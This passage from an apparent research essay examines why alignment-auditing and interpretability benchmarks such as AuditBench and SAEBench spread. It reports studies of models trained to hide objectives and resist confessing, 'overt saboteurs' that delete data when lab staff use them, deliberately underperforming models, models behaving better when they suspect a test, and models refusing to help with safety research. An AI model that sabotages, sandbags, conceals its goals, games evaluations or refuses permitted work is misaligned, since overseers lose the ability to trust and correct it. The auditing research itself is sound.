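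A fairer comparison would use two versions of the same work. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, trains nested dictionaries of several sizes so that the earliest features learn broad concepts. It has a forum version, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, and a conference version, *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The conference version reports slightly less accurate reconstruction of activations but much less absorption. If authors regularly added standard tests between such versions, especially after reviewers had asked for them, that would support the reviewer explanation. Even then, the later version might include more tests just because its authors had more time or better benchmarks had come out.

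Researchers also differ in how much they need reviewers' approval. A doctoral student may need conference papers to get a job, while a frontier lab can publish on its own website and still find a large audience. Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that elite labs already escape the pressure of benchmarks. If the labs do, reviewers' demands should affect university researchers most, and the labs will be freer to choose which tests to run and which to promote.

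## How do frontier labs influence which evaluations others use?

A frontier lab can choose its own tests without worrying much about reviewers, but its choice doesn't automatically affect which tests other researchers use. To influence them, a lab can build a benchmark, give away the models and tools needed to run it, mentor the people who will use it, fund their work, hire them, or make clear which results it would act on. AuditBench illustrates several of these channels.

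### From one test model to fifty-six

AuditBench grew out of a game in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to investigate it blind. In August 2025 Marks proposed turning such audits into a shared measure of progress. Later that year Anthropic published an open-source replication of the game's model on its Alignment Science blog. AuditBench followed in March 2026, with Marks among its authors. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote in the announcement that the lack of a standard testbed had held the field back.

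Five of the 11 authors worked at Anthropic, and five more were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which researchers from outside the company work with its staff. The other author came from the University of Freiburg and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors.

Anyone who reports the standard AuditBench score also accepts its builders' choices. Sheshadri and colleagues built all 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained them to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. For each of the 14 behaviours, they trained four models, combining two ways of implanting the behaviour (training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it) with two ways of discouraging the model from confessing it. They also chose the investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rule for scoring its guesses.

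The mix of models makes a large difference to the scores. With the best tool, a second language model writes varied passages for the target to continue, and the investigator looks for clues in the continuations. It succeeded in 58.0% of audits overall. On the models trained on documents, it succeeded 86.6% or 82.6% of the time, depending on how the builders had discouraged confession. Since the four groups of models are equal in size, its average on the models trained on conversations must have been about

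(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31%

If three quarters of the models had learned their behaviour from documents, the same tool would have scored about 71%. An equal split is a natural choice, but nobody knows which mix best resembles flaws that arise by accident.

There is little sign that Anthropic used this freedom to make its own products look good. The comparison included Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent, which tests a model in many simulated conversations. Giving the investigator Petri's results lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, and Sheshadri and colleagues reported this even though Kai Fronsdal, Petri's first author, helped write the paper. They explain that Petri's default scenarios mostly give the model chances to commit sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

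### What other researchers took from AuditBench

Anthropic and its fellows released AuditBench's models, training data and investigator, along with the code for making more models. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made early use of the benchmark in *Introspection Adapters*, but three of them had also co-written AuditBench, so this isn't adoption in the strict sense. They trained an add-on that gets a model to describe what it has learned. An investigator with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, because the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for the best earlier tool.

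Other researchers soon used AuditBench too. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), at Tara Research, the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Quebec, tested a way of pushing a model's activations towards honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. AuditBench was one of four extra tests of whether the method worked in new settings. Steering doubled the rate at which they discovered hidden behaviours, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, had found that steering towards honesty cut audit success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The two teams steered differently and may have measured discovery differently. Still, Herbster and colleagues evidently used the benchmark without treating its builders' result on honesty steering as conclusive.

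*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, tests two methods for finding what fine-tuning changed in a model. One beat earlier methods on the AuditBench models trained on documents but barely helped on those trained on conversations. AuditBench's builders intended it for this kind of use, comparing new methods with old ones on the same 56 models.

Many of the later users took only a part of AuditBench:

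- **The investigator.** Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Cisco, gave their own models hidden preferences, such as a liking for the soft drink Fanta. They then tested whether their method made the preferences easier to find. For Fanta, detection rose from 17% to 67% with AuditBench's investigator and from 33% to 100% with Petri.
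- **The models.** In October 2026 Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models on the outputs of AuditBench's secretive ones. The new models confessed more often, in 65% of answers instead of 22% when asked most directly. The three researchers, who work at the nonprofit Redwood Research, counted confessions because running full investigators on hundreds of models would have cost too much.
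- **The recipe.** Also in October, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, rebuilt four of the behaviours to show that a different starting point causes fewer side effects. Their affiliations include ETH Zurich, Carnegie Mellon and MATS.

Two more papers followed in November. *WaXup*, by Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), all at Google DeepMind, improves on the method of training models to describe themselves. Its main result on AuditBench is that models stated their hidden behaviour more often, by 4.7 percentage points. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it faster. They used seven AuditBench models, selected by preregistered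 criteria that included how clearly each model showed its behaviour. One author works at Anthropic and several are at MATS.

At least five papers that used some part of AuditBench in 2026 have no Anthropic author. This is good evidence that its use has spread beyond the lab, but weaker evidence that others accept its way of measuring success. Prasanna, Kane and their colleagues needed models with known secrets and scored them in their own ways, so they used AuditBench more as a set of released models than as a benchmark. Prasanna and colleagues add that their idea requires a model organism that strategically evades audits, and that no existing one does so reliably. For them, AuditBench was the nearest substitute.

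Other researchers on the same problem used different models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses its own set, built at Northeastern University, of models with hidden biases in medical reasoning. It argues that builders should also check whether a model organism still behaves like a normal model, and says AuditBench reports only how often the planted behaviour appears, though AuditBench's paper does mention further checks in an appendix. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), from the University of Bonn, uses suspect models from five model families, trained in several ways, so that no quirk of one recipe could explain its results. AuditBench's two model families and four recipes would have ruled out that explanation less well.

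### How a government institute reused Petri

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, adopted Anthropic's tool Petri but changed it substantially. Models sometimes realise they are being tested and behave better as a result. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a new testing environment, built on top of Petri, that imitates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company. Models suspected a test much less often in this environment than in Petri itself. When AISI ran real tasks from its own staff through the environment, models couldn't reliably tell the results from records of the original work. They could still tell safety tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves revealed which were tests.

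AISI used the tool on three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, as part of a continuing collaboration with the company. AISI found no sabotage of safety research, although two of the models often refused to help with such research. Anthropic had thus provided both the models and the starting point for the test. That could make an evaluator less independent, but AISI wrote its own scenarios and fixed a weakness that makes models look safer than they are.

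Talaei and colleagues also rewrote Petri's instructions, because the defaults target harmful behaviour and a preference for Fanta is harmless. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an experiment in which Petri's auditors received different background materials, such as a real codebase or records of the target's past behaviour, and concludes that these materials can affect what an auditor gets a model to do. Two teams that both report using Petri may therefore have run rather different tests.

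### Mentors, money and jobs

Mentoring can lead researchers to adopt a benchmark before they have compared it with others. A fellow who joins a lab's project will probably start with the mentor's problem and tools, and may keep using them after moving elsewhere. The author lists of papers that use AuditBench fit this pattern. In *Introspection Adapters*, the first three authors were Anthropic Fellows working with Anthropic staff, and in the paper by Nutter and colleagues, both first authors list MATS as an affiliation. But people who already care about auditing are also more likely to apply to these programmes, so the author lists don't show that mentoring led to the use of AuditBench.

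The clearest claim about a mentor's influence concerns SAEs, which teams at Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture introduced to the study of language models in 2023. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of their later popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, and to the number of enthusiastic young people Nanda was mentoring. This is one researcher's impression, and Garriga-Alonso admits to not following the excitement at its height in 2024. Anthropic was also promoting SAEs at the time with Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which strengthening one feature made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. It is hard to say how much of the enthusiasm came from either source.

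Jobs were concentrated too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), members of its interpretability team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time posts in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on their own team. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the employers' shares, and 1 divided by the total gives the number of equally large employers that would be just as concentrated. Even if each of the other 33 posts had been at a different organisation, this number would have been

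1 / [(17/50)² + 33 × (1/50)²] ≈ 7.8

A field with 34 employers would thus have been about as concentrated as one with eight equal employers. The real equivalent was probably fewer than eight, since other organisations also employed more than one person. The estimate was rough and came from a post about job openings, and the field was growing quickly, so Anthropic's share could be very different in 2026.

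Anthropic hired ten people for the team in 2023 and described its plans for the benefit of readers considering a career in the area. A lab's hiring can also influence people it never employs. If a hundred students believe that good results on AuditBench would help them get one of ten jobs at Anthropic, all hundred have a reason to use it, and the ninety who aren't hired will take that experience elsewhere.

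Funding is harder to trace because author lists identify employers and programmes more reliably than funders. A fellowship is partly funding, since it gives someone time to work on a problem the lab helped choose. Free artifacts such as Gemma Scope are another form of funding. Either could steer researchers towards a lab's preferred methods, even if the lab sets no conditions on which benchmark they use.

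### Showing which results would matter

Labs also influence researchers by showing what they would take seriously. People who build auditing tools could learn from Marks's proposal what at least one Anthropic researcher would count as progress. A lab can discourage work in the same way. Garriga-Alonso thinks opinion turned against SAEs when Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it was disappointed with them and was moving to probes.

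A lab may encourage others to use one evaluation while relying on a different one itself. Anthropic trained three "overt saboteurs" from an internal model to find out whether its own audits would catch a dangerous model. The saboteurs delete data or break code, mainly when Anthropic's own staff are using them. This test is closer to the decision Anthropic has to make than an audit of a modified Llama is, but outside researchers can't repeat it without access to the internal model. They can test their tools on AuditBench instead, though a tool that does well there may not interest Anthropic.

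### Knowledge, access or power

Researchers might follow a lab's choice of benchmarks because the lab knows more, because it has better access to models and computing power, or because it controls careers. Relying on a lab's expertise is often sensible, but researchers who follow a lab for career reasons may do so whether or not the benchmark is valid.

Groups that adopt whatever a lab endorses add no evidence for a benchmark beyond the endorsement itself, whether they trust the lab's judgement or want its jobs. The number of users therefore adds evidence only if some of them checked the benchmark for themselves.

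Some users of AuditBench did check it for themselves. Kane and colleagues tested whether the models displayed their behaviours before relying on them, and Nutter and colleagues examined the side effects of the training recipe, so both groups chose AuditBench at least partly on their own judgement. The papers from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research are also hard to explain by career pressure alone, since the researchers already had jobs elsewhere. But people do move between these organisations, and a handful of papers can't show what motivates most users.

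Changes in a lab's circumstances would be more informative, because the three reasons for following it lead to different predictions:

| Why researchers follow the lab | If a respected researcher leaves the lab | If outsiders release equally good test models | If the lab stops hiring in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows more | Some follow the researcher's new choices | Little change until the outsiders earn trust | Little change |
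| It has better access | Most keep using the lab's materials | Use spreads to the new models | Little change |
| It controls careers | Most keep using the lab's benchmark | Little change | Use falls, especially among job-seekers |

Labs often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell why other researchers follow them. Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and moved its own researchers to other work at the same time. People who trusted its judgement and people who wanted to work there both had a reason to stop working on SAEs, so a fall in interest can't show which group was larger. A hiring freeze caused by a general budget cut would be a cleaner test of the career motive, because it would give researchers no new reason to doubt the method.

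It would also help to compare how readily researchers use AuditBench and free test models from outside the frontier labs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes one such release, of models that deliberately underperform on tests, with the code hosted by AISI. If researchers mainly need access to good test models, they should use these about as readily as AuditBench when they suit the project. AuditBench has many more models and a wider range of behaviours, which the comparison would have to allow for. Shenoy and colleagues tested their method on both, so at least for them one did not replace the other.

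### Labs that pull in different directions

The labs have disagreed about SAEs, which weakens the lab-influence explanation. While Google DeepMind's team turned to probes, Anthropic used SAEs to trace many circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes an answer. Garriga-Alonso adds that Lee Sharkey's research group abandoned SAEs for a method that breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in 2026, well after Google DeepMind had lost some of its enthusiasm for SAEs.

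Individual labs aren't consistent either. Google DeepMind published a larger suite of SAEs after reducing its research on them. Anthropic's researchers used SAEs in their work, then helped build a benchmark on which SAEs gave an auditor little benefit.

A student who wants to impress every lab will therefore get conflicting advice. If each lab mainly influences its own fellows, collaborators and applicants, several competing benchmarks will probably emerge, each popular in one lab's network. The use of AuditBench at Google DeepMind is therefore more informative than another paper by Anthropic Fellows would be. Boëlle and colleagues had no obvious reason to promote a rival's benchmark, but they needed hard test models and earlier results to compare with, and AuditBench offered both.

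## What do statistical studies of benchmark uptake find?

A handful of papers that use AuditBench can't show why researchers in general choose one benchmark over another. Statistical studies compare many benchmarks and look for what the popular ones have in common. The four main studies don't include AuditBench or SAEBench, so they are evidence about how benchmarks usually spread but not about how these two did.

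*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released from 2018 to 2026 and placed only seven in its "Popular" tier, which is for community standards and benchmarks with strong citation records. Public availability alone cannot explain why those seven became popular, because at least 137 of the 195 had public GitHub repositories. However, Solanke classed those 137 repositories as stale, so some of the benchmarks may have been available but hard to run.

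### Famous authors and working code

Chu and colleagues collected every benchmark they could find on three risks of language models: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (planted text that misleads a model) and hallucination. They found 31, released between November 2022 and November 2024. They collected as a control group 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce benchmarks.

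The study mainly measured uptake by citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Dividing by time stops older papers from ranking higher just because they have had longer to collect citations. To test usability, two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code, giving up if it still didn't work after four hours. They got 68% of the benchmarks to run, but only 39% ran without fixes. Getting an example to work took about two hours on average.

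| Factor | Relation to citations per day among the 31 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Highest h-index among the authors | Rank correlation of 0.71 |
| Runnable code, compared with no accessible code | More citations (p = 0.004) |
| Tidiness and upkeep of the code | No significant correlation |
| Publication status | No significant difference (p = 0.072) |
| Region | No significant difference (p = 0.152) |
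| Industry involvement | No significant difference (p = 0.834) |

A researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

The result on runnable code fits the convenience explanation. People who adopt a benchmark to save time should care much more about whether its code works than whether it is elegant, and Chu and colleagues found that pattern. But the comparison group was tiny. At most seven of the 31 benchmarks had no accessible code, and only three had code that the testers couldn't run, so the study could not establish whether working code attracts more citations than broken code. Teams that release working code may also take more care over their test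 questions, which could also explain the citations. The study of research mice avoided this problem by following the same mice before and after access became cheaper, but these benchmarks had no comparable change in access.

The correlation with the h-index is the strongest in the study. With 31 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The benchmark's own success doesn't explain the correlation, because one paper can raise its author's h-index by at most one.

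Benchmarks by famous authors could attract more citations for several reasons. Experienced researchers may build better benchmarks, and users may recognise the quality, as the consensus explanation holds. People may also notice a famous author's work first or trust it without checking, which could start an information cascade. Sociologists call the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it the Matthew effect. Some famous authors may also work at frontier labs, in which case part of the correlation could reflect lab influence. Chu and colleagues say they cannot separate fame from quality because there is no accepted way to measure the scientific quality of many benchmarks at once. They found no significant correlation between authors' fame and the quality of their code. This counts against the idea that famous authors just release better software, but it doesn't show whether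 their benchmarks measure the right thing.

The result is harder to interpret because it relies on citations. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, read 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets and found that only a small fraction reported results on them. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) points out that citation counts also depend on where and when a paper appeared, the size of its research community and what is in fashion.

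An author's fame could increase a benchmark's citations without affecting its use. Suppose 20 papers use each of two benchmarks, and another 60 mention only the more famous author's benchmark as background. That benchmark then has 80 citations and the other has 20, although researchers use them equally.

Benchmarks get about as many citations per day as the 382 control papers on the same topics, and more GitHub stars. This comparison is useful for someone deciding whether to build a benchmark, but it doesn't explain why some benchmarks do better than others.

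### What 31 benchmarks can't rule out

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small. If a factor's true correlation with citations per day were 0.3, a standard test on 31 benchmarks would miss it about 63% of the time. Chu and colleagues also corrected their correlations for the number of tests they ran, which reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. They calculated that some tests comparing the 31 benchmarks with the control papers had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but this calculation doesn't apply to comparisons among the 31 benchmarks.

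The test of industry involvement, for example, could miss a real difference in citations. Suppose 10 of the 31 benchmarks had an author from industry. A randomly chosen industry benchmark would have to be cited more than a randomly chosen non-industry one about 78% of the time for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If that figure were 65%, which would still be a sizeable advantage, the test would miss it about 70% of the time.

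Chu and colleagues reply that their 31 benchmarks are a census of all that met their criteria, not a sample. A census is enough to describe what happened to those 31, but it still provides only 31 cases for judging whether industry involvement helps benchmarks in general.

Industry involvement is also a poor measure of lab influence. Chu and colleagues counted a benchmark as involving industry if any company took part. Their own paper would count, because one of its authors works at the software company Flexera. Suppose three of ten industry benchmarks came from frontier labs and had twice the usual number of citations, while the other seven had the usual number. The industry average would be only 30% above normal, a difference that a small study could easily miss. The measure also leaves out benchmarks that a university built and a frontier lab promoted.

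There is slight evidence that promotion matters. Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 researchers and asked an open question about what else affects a benchmark's visibility. Four mentioned blog posts from major labs such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They gave this answer unprompted, which makes it more interesting than if they had chosen it from a list, but it concerns visibility rather than use.

The result on publication status is little evidence for or against the reviewer explanation, because it concerns where the benchmarks' own papers appeared, not reviews of later papers that use them. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models, had more than 2,600 citations while still a preprint, according to Solanke. Conference publication may well help a benchmark too, since the p-value was 0.072 and there were so few cases.

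### What developers advertise

Baack and colleagues measured uptake by which benchmarks developers choose to present publicly. They checked 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found 231 benchmarks across 112 of the releases, and the other 27 mentioned none.

Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

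Developers' own benchmarks make up at most a quarter of the 146 that only one developer used. Developers had wholly or partly built just 36 of all the benchmarks they reported, so other people must have built at least 110 of the 146.

This is evidence against a simple version of the lab-influence explanation, in which the large developers jointly set one agenda for everybody. It is weaker evidence that developers disagree about what is worth measuring. Companies have a reason to announce results on tests where their models do well, so two companies with identical views about benchmarks could still advertise different ones. Including a benchmark in an announcement also does not show that a developer has judged it sound. Developers kept advertising results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, after critics had reported errors in it.

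Baack and colleagues also recorded where the benchmarks' authors worked. Industry employed 43.9% of them and universities 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those that Western developers used, industry's share was 64.5%. These are shares of authors, so a benchmark with 100 university authors counts as much as 20 benchmarks with five industry authors each.

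The higher figures for 2025 may not show a growing role for industry, because the data come from a single year of announcements. The sample includes older benchmarks only if developers were still using them in 2025, while new ones had not yet had time to fall out of use. A company can also advertise its own new benchmark before anyone else has had time to adopt it. About half of the 36 benchmarks that developers had helped build came out in 2025, so industry's share of that year's benchmarks may shrink as some of them fall out of use.

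None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, harmful behaviour or other safety problems. Developers may still have run such tests, which they usually report in technical documents called model cards, but Baack and colleagues left these out. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) did include model cards and found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents from major developers, but it studied how benchmarks stop distinguishing between models, not why developers choose them.

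Developers can also influence the field by choosing among benchmarks that other people built. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that most came from universities, and that publications about new models used only a small and idiosyncratic selection of the datasets. If researchers pay attention to that selection, a lab could make a university's benchmark popular by using it.

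Appearing at a top conference seems to do little to get a benchmark into industry indices or labs' model cards. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) gathered 522 benchmarks from these three sources. Of the 321 from conference papers, only 13 also appeared in either of the other two. Labs and conferences thus draw attention to largely separate sets of benchmarks, but testing lab influence would also require knowing which set researchers go on to use.

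### Twelve institutions and half of the use

Two older studies used data from Papers with Code, the leaderboard site that closed in 2025. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined how machine learning papers used datasets from 2015 to 2020. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or translation, and measured how unevenly each group spread its use across datasets with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

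G = [n / (n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average. The double sum adds up the differences between every pair of datasets, counting each pair twice, and the first factor corrects for small samples. If papers use all the datasets equally, G is 0, and if they use only one, G is 1. With four datasets that papers used 1, 1, 1 and 7 times, the differences add up to 36 and the average is 2.5, so

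G = (4/3) × 36 / (2 × 16 × 2.5) = 0.6

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as in this example. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The rise was weaker in language processing, where researchers created new datasets more often.

They then traced 43,140 uses of datasets to the institutions where the datasets' last authors worked. Twelve institutions, including both universities and companies, accounted for more than half of those uses.

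All four explanations predict this kind of concentration. The twelve institutions may have built the best datasets, or they may have been the only ones that could afford to build large datasets and release them for free. Reviewers may have insisted on familiar names, and the institutions may have used their standing to promote their own work. Koch and colleagues give two innocent reasons for the concentration. Researchers need to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good, and some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are available to only a few organisations.

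Researchers may share few benchmarks even when usage is concentrated. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counted the tests that 152 papers ran on AI models for satellite images and other geographical data. The coefficient was 0.51, not far below the median that Koch and colleagues found. But the papers used 401 benchmarks, and on average only 27% of a paper's benchmarks were among the ten most popular. A few benchmarks were much more popular than the rest, but two papers picked at random could easily have had none in common.

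Researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. In half of the task groups, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of use. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested their methods on a dataset made for image generation. This is some evidence against the consensus explanation, because a team that chose a dataset purely for what it measures would presumably often prefer one built for its task. The evidence isn't decisive, since a dataset can suit a task its builders never considered, and researchers sometimes add new labels to adapt it. GPQA changed purpose in a similar way when it moved from oversight research to model announcements.

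### What popular datasets had in common

Ott and colleagues found that about half of the 3,765 language processing and computer vision benchmarks they studied had results from fewer than three different dates. To find out how popular benchmarks differed from the rest, they compared 20 popular and 20 unpopular datasets that had their first results in 2018. They measured popularity by the number of papers that reported results, not by citations. The median was 14 papers for the popular datasets and 2 for the unpopular ones.

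| Trait | Popular datasets | Unpopular datasets | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |
| Number of kinds of task (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Number of component benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Number of institutions (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 |
| Launched as part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |

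The leaderboard result is the most convincing, although only seven of the 20 popular datasets had a leaderboard. A leaderboard lets researchers compare scores without collecting them from dozens of papers, so it could itself increase a dataset's use. Ott and colleagues also regard it as a sign that the builders made the dataset easy to use. Both explanations suggest that convenience and comparability matter more than a shared judgement of quality. But builders who believe in their dataset are probably more willing to run a leaderboard, so quality could also partly explain the dataset's popularity.

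The number of tasks may be a result of a dataset's popularity rather than a cause. Ott and colleagues included tasks that the builders had never planned, and a dataset used by 14 teams has more chances to be put to a new use than one used by two.

The evidence on top institutions is weaker than its p-value suggests. Ott and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.05. If nine of the popular datasets had come from top institutions instead of ten, that p-value would have been about 0.10. They also tested several traits, so at least one was more likely to look significant by chance.

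This result doesn't contradict the finding that industry involvement made no detectable difference. Ott and colleagues put top universities and top companies in one category, so they were measuring something closer to reputation than to industry involvement. The correlation with authors' h-index also points to reputation. Neither study shows whether frontier labs have an advantage over famous universities.

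The two older studies aren't fully independent, because both relied on the website Papers with Code. Ott and colleagues estimated that the site had captured only about a third of record-setting results. Koch and colleagues found that the papers it missed tended to have little impact, so relying on the site may have made benchmark use look more concentrated than it was.

### What each study can separate

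The convenience explanation has the most direct support, from the results on runnable code and leaderboards. Reputation is also associated with popularity, but that association could reflect quality, copying or influence. None of the four studies recorded what reviewers had requested or surveyed users about whether they thought a benchmark was valid, so the reviewer and consensus explanations remain largely untested.

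| Study | Measure of uptake | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Citations per day | Having working code from having tidy code | An author's fame from a benchmark's quality, or frontier labs from other companies |
| Baack and colleagues | Mentions in model announcements | Benchmarks that several developers share from those only one uses | A developer's scientific judgement from its marketing |
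| Koch and colleagues | Papers that use a dataset | Datasets made for a task from borrowed ones | Quality, cost and prestige as reasons for concentration |
| Ott and colleagues | Papers that report results | Popular datasets' leaderboards from their links to competitions | Top companies from top universities, or ease of use from careful design |

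## Does use fall when a benchmark or its method is shown to be flawed?

Users were not asked in any of these studies whether they thought a benchmark was valid, but changes in use can provide indirect evidence. If researchers use a benchmark because they judge it valid, some should stop when someone publishes good evidence that it isn't. People who use it because it is free, or because reviewers expect it, have much less reason to stop.

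Suppose 100 groups use a benchmark, and 60 of them do so at least partly because they think it is valid. Critics then report a serious flaw, and half of those 60 groups read the report and accept it. If 20 of these 30 groups still have another good enough reason to run the benchmark, only ten stop. In general, the fall in use is

b × a × (1 − r)

where b is the share of users who believe in the benchmark, a is the share of believers who accept the criticism, and r is the share of those who have another sufficient reason to continue. Here it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 10%. A small fall therefore doesn't show that few users believed in the benchmark. But it does change what the remaining use means, because only 30 of the 90 groups that carry on still think the benchmark is valid.

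A large fall in use wouldn't prove that users had judged the benchmark for themselves. An information cascade, in which people copy earlier adopters, can also collapse when new evidence appears, and researchers who follow a lab may drop the benchmark when the lab does.

### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

In May 2026 Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench evaluations of an SAE's overall quality. Two of them did badly:

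- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for example because every doctor in its training data was a man. The evaluator switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** starts with a separate classifier for each of several professions. The evaluator switches off the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether it gets worse while the others keep working.

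Chanin began by measuring noise. This meant running each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and changing only the random seed, which controls the arbitrary choices a program makes. Any difference between the runs was therefore noise. If someone scores two SAEs once each, the smallest difference they can trust at the 95% level is about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

where s is the standard deviation across runs, and 2.78 allows for having only five of them. At the standard setting, which switches off ten features, TPP had an average score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.039, which is more than the average score itself.

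In another test, Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. A good metric should give higher scores to SAEs whose features match the known ones more closely. At the standard setting, TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with this match, no better than chance. SCR's correlation was 0.65, but it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the known features. When Chanin switched off 500 features instead of ten, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

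Chanin also saved copies of SAEs during training and scored each one. The scores should rise as an SAE learns, but with 50 or more features switched off, TPP scores fell for every SAE in the audit. SCR scores fell at the standard setting for two of the four SAEs in the main comparison.

SAE designers usually need to compare versions that differ only slightly. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and calculated 34 scores, counting different settings of a metric separately. Only seven differed reliably between versions. Four of those seven measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, a measure that SAEBench's builders had warned can be misleading. On several of the other scores, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

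Chanin tested training and similar SAEs on only one language model, Gemma 2 2B, and the audit's artificial activations may differ from real ones. Across variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. SCR may therefore work well on some real models, but nobody can check which ones.

Chanin recommends avoiding TPP and SCR, but another experiment in the same paper gives researchers some reason to hesitate before following this advice. In one version, Chanin shuffled a working SAE's decoder so that each feature added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In another, Chanin gave the SAE random weights.

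| Evaluation | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (detecting concepts from a few features) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (the same with many more datasets) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation (predicting activity from a description) | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL (editing one fact without changing others) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
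| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation did not detect the broken decoder because they depend only on the encoder. TPP, SCR and RAVEL detected it, but SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma 2 2B. A researcher who studies another model and drops TPP and SCR therefore can't test the decoder with any of the six evaluations. Reconstruction error would still reveal a shuffled decoder, but it would not show whether the decoder's features are useful for changing what a model does.

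If researchers use SAEBench because they trust its metrics, the failure of TPP and SCR should lead them to stop ranking SAEs by those two metrics, for example, but not necessarily to abandon the whole suite. Vafaii and colleagues' October 2026 comparison with Gemma Scope used sparse probing, which is not one of the two, but they might have chosen it even if TPP and SCR had not failed.

### Good scores without good features

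Researchers had begun to question the scores before Chanin's audit. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random model has learned nothing, so its features can't represent anything learned.

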